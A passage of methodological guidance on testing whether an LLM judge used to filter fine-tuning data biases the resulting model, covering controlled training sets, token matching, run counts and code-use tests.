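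Next, the developer compares the kept and dropped examples in the real pool, using measures such as median length, the share with numbered steps, the share with code and the proportion kept from each kind of task. Differences between the two groups don't prove bias, since the dropped answers may be worse. But if the kept group has less code and the judge also gives code lower scores in the controlled test, bias becomes a much more likely explanation.

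The third step is to train the same base model on different selections.

| Training set | How to choose the examples |
|---|---|
| Filtered | Use the filter's normal selection |
| Random | Draw examples at random until the answers contain as many tokens as the filtered set's |
| Matched | Ignore the scores, but copy the filtered set's mix of task, length and format |
| Within groups | Take the highest-scoring examples in each group, keeping the pool's original mix |

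Matching the number of answer tokens in the filtered and random sets is important because each token adds to the training signal. If the filtered answers are 42% longer on average, the random set needs 42% more examples. The larger random set will also cover more prompts, so a second random set with the same number of examples as the filtered set is a useful check.

The difference between the matched and random students estimates the effect of the changed mix. The difference between the filtered and matched students estimates how much the judge helped by choosing better examples of each kind. The developer should draw the matched set from the whole pool, including examples the filter kept. Drawing only from rejected examples would make the matched set worse than average and exaggerate the judge's contribution.

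Each training set needs several runs, preferably with two base models, since Lamparth and colleagues show that a correction's effect can depend on the starting model. Small benchmarks can't reliably detect modest effects. On 1,000 problems with accuracy near 50%, the difference in accuracy between two students has a standard error of about two percentage points.

Answer keys and automatic tests can measure accuracy without a judge. The developer should also record the length of the students' answers to the same prompts, how often they use numbered steps and how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. The tests should include tasks that the filter didn't target, because Guha and colleagues sharply lowered their student's programming score by removing maths answers with long paragraphs.

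Measuring the student's use of code requires two tests. In the first, the prompt sets maths problems without specifying the form of the solution, and the developer counts how many solutions are programs. In the second, the prompt asks for a program, and the developer runs it to check the answer. If the filtered student writes fewer programs than an unfiltered one in the first test but does equally well in the second, the filter has changed how often the student writes programs unprompted, but not its ability to write them. For questions without an answer key, human raters or a judge model from another family can compare answers of similar length.
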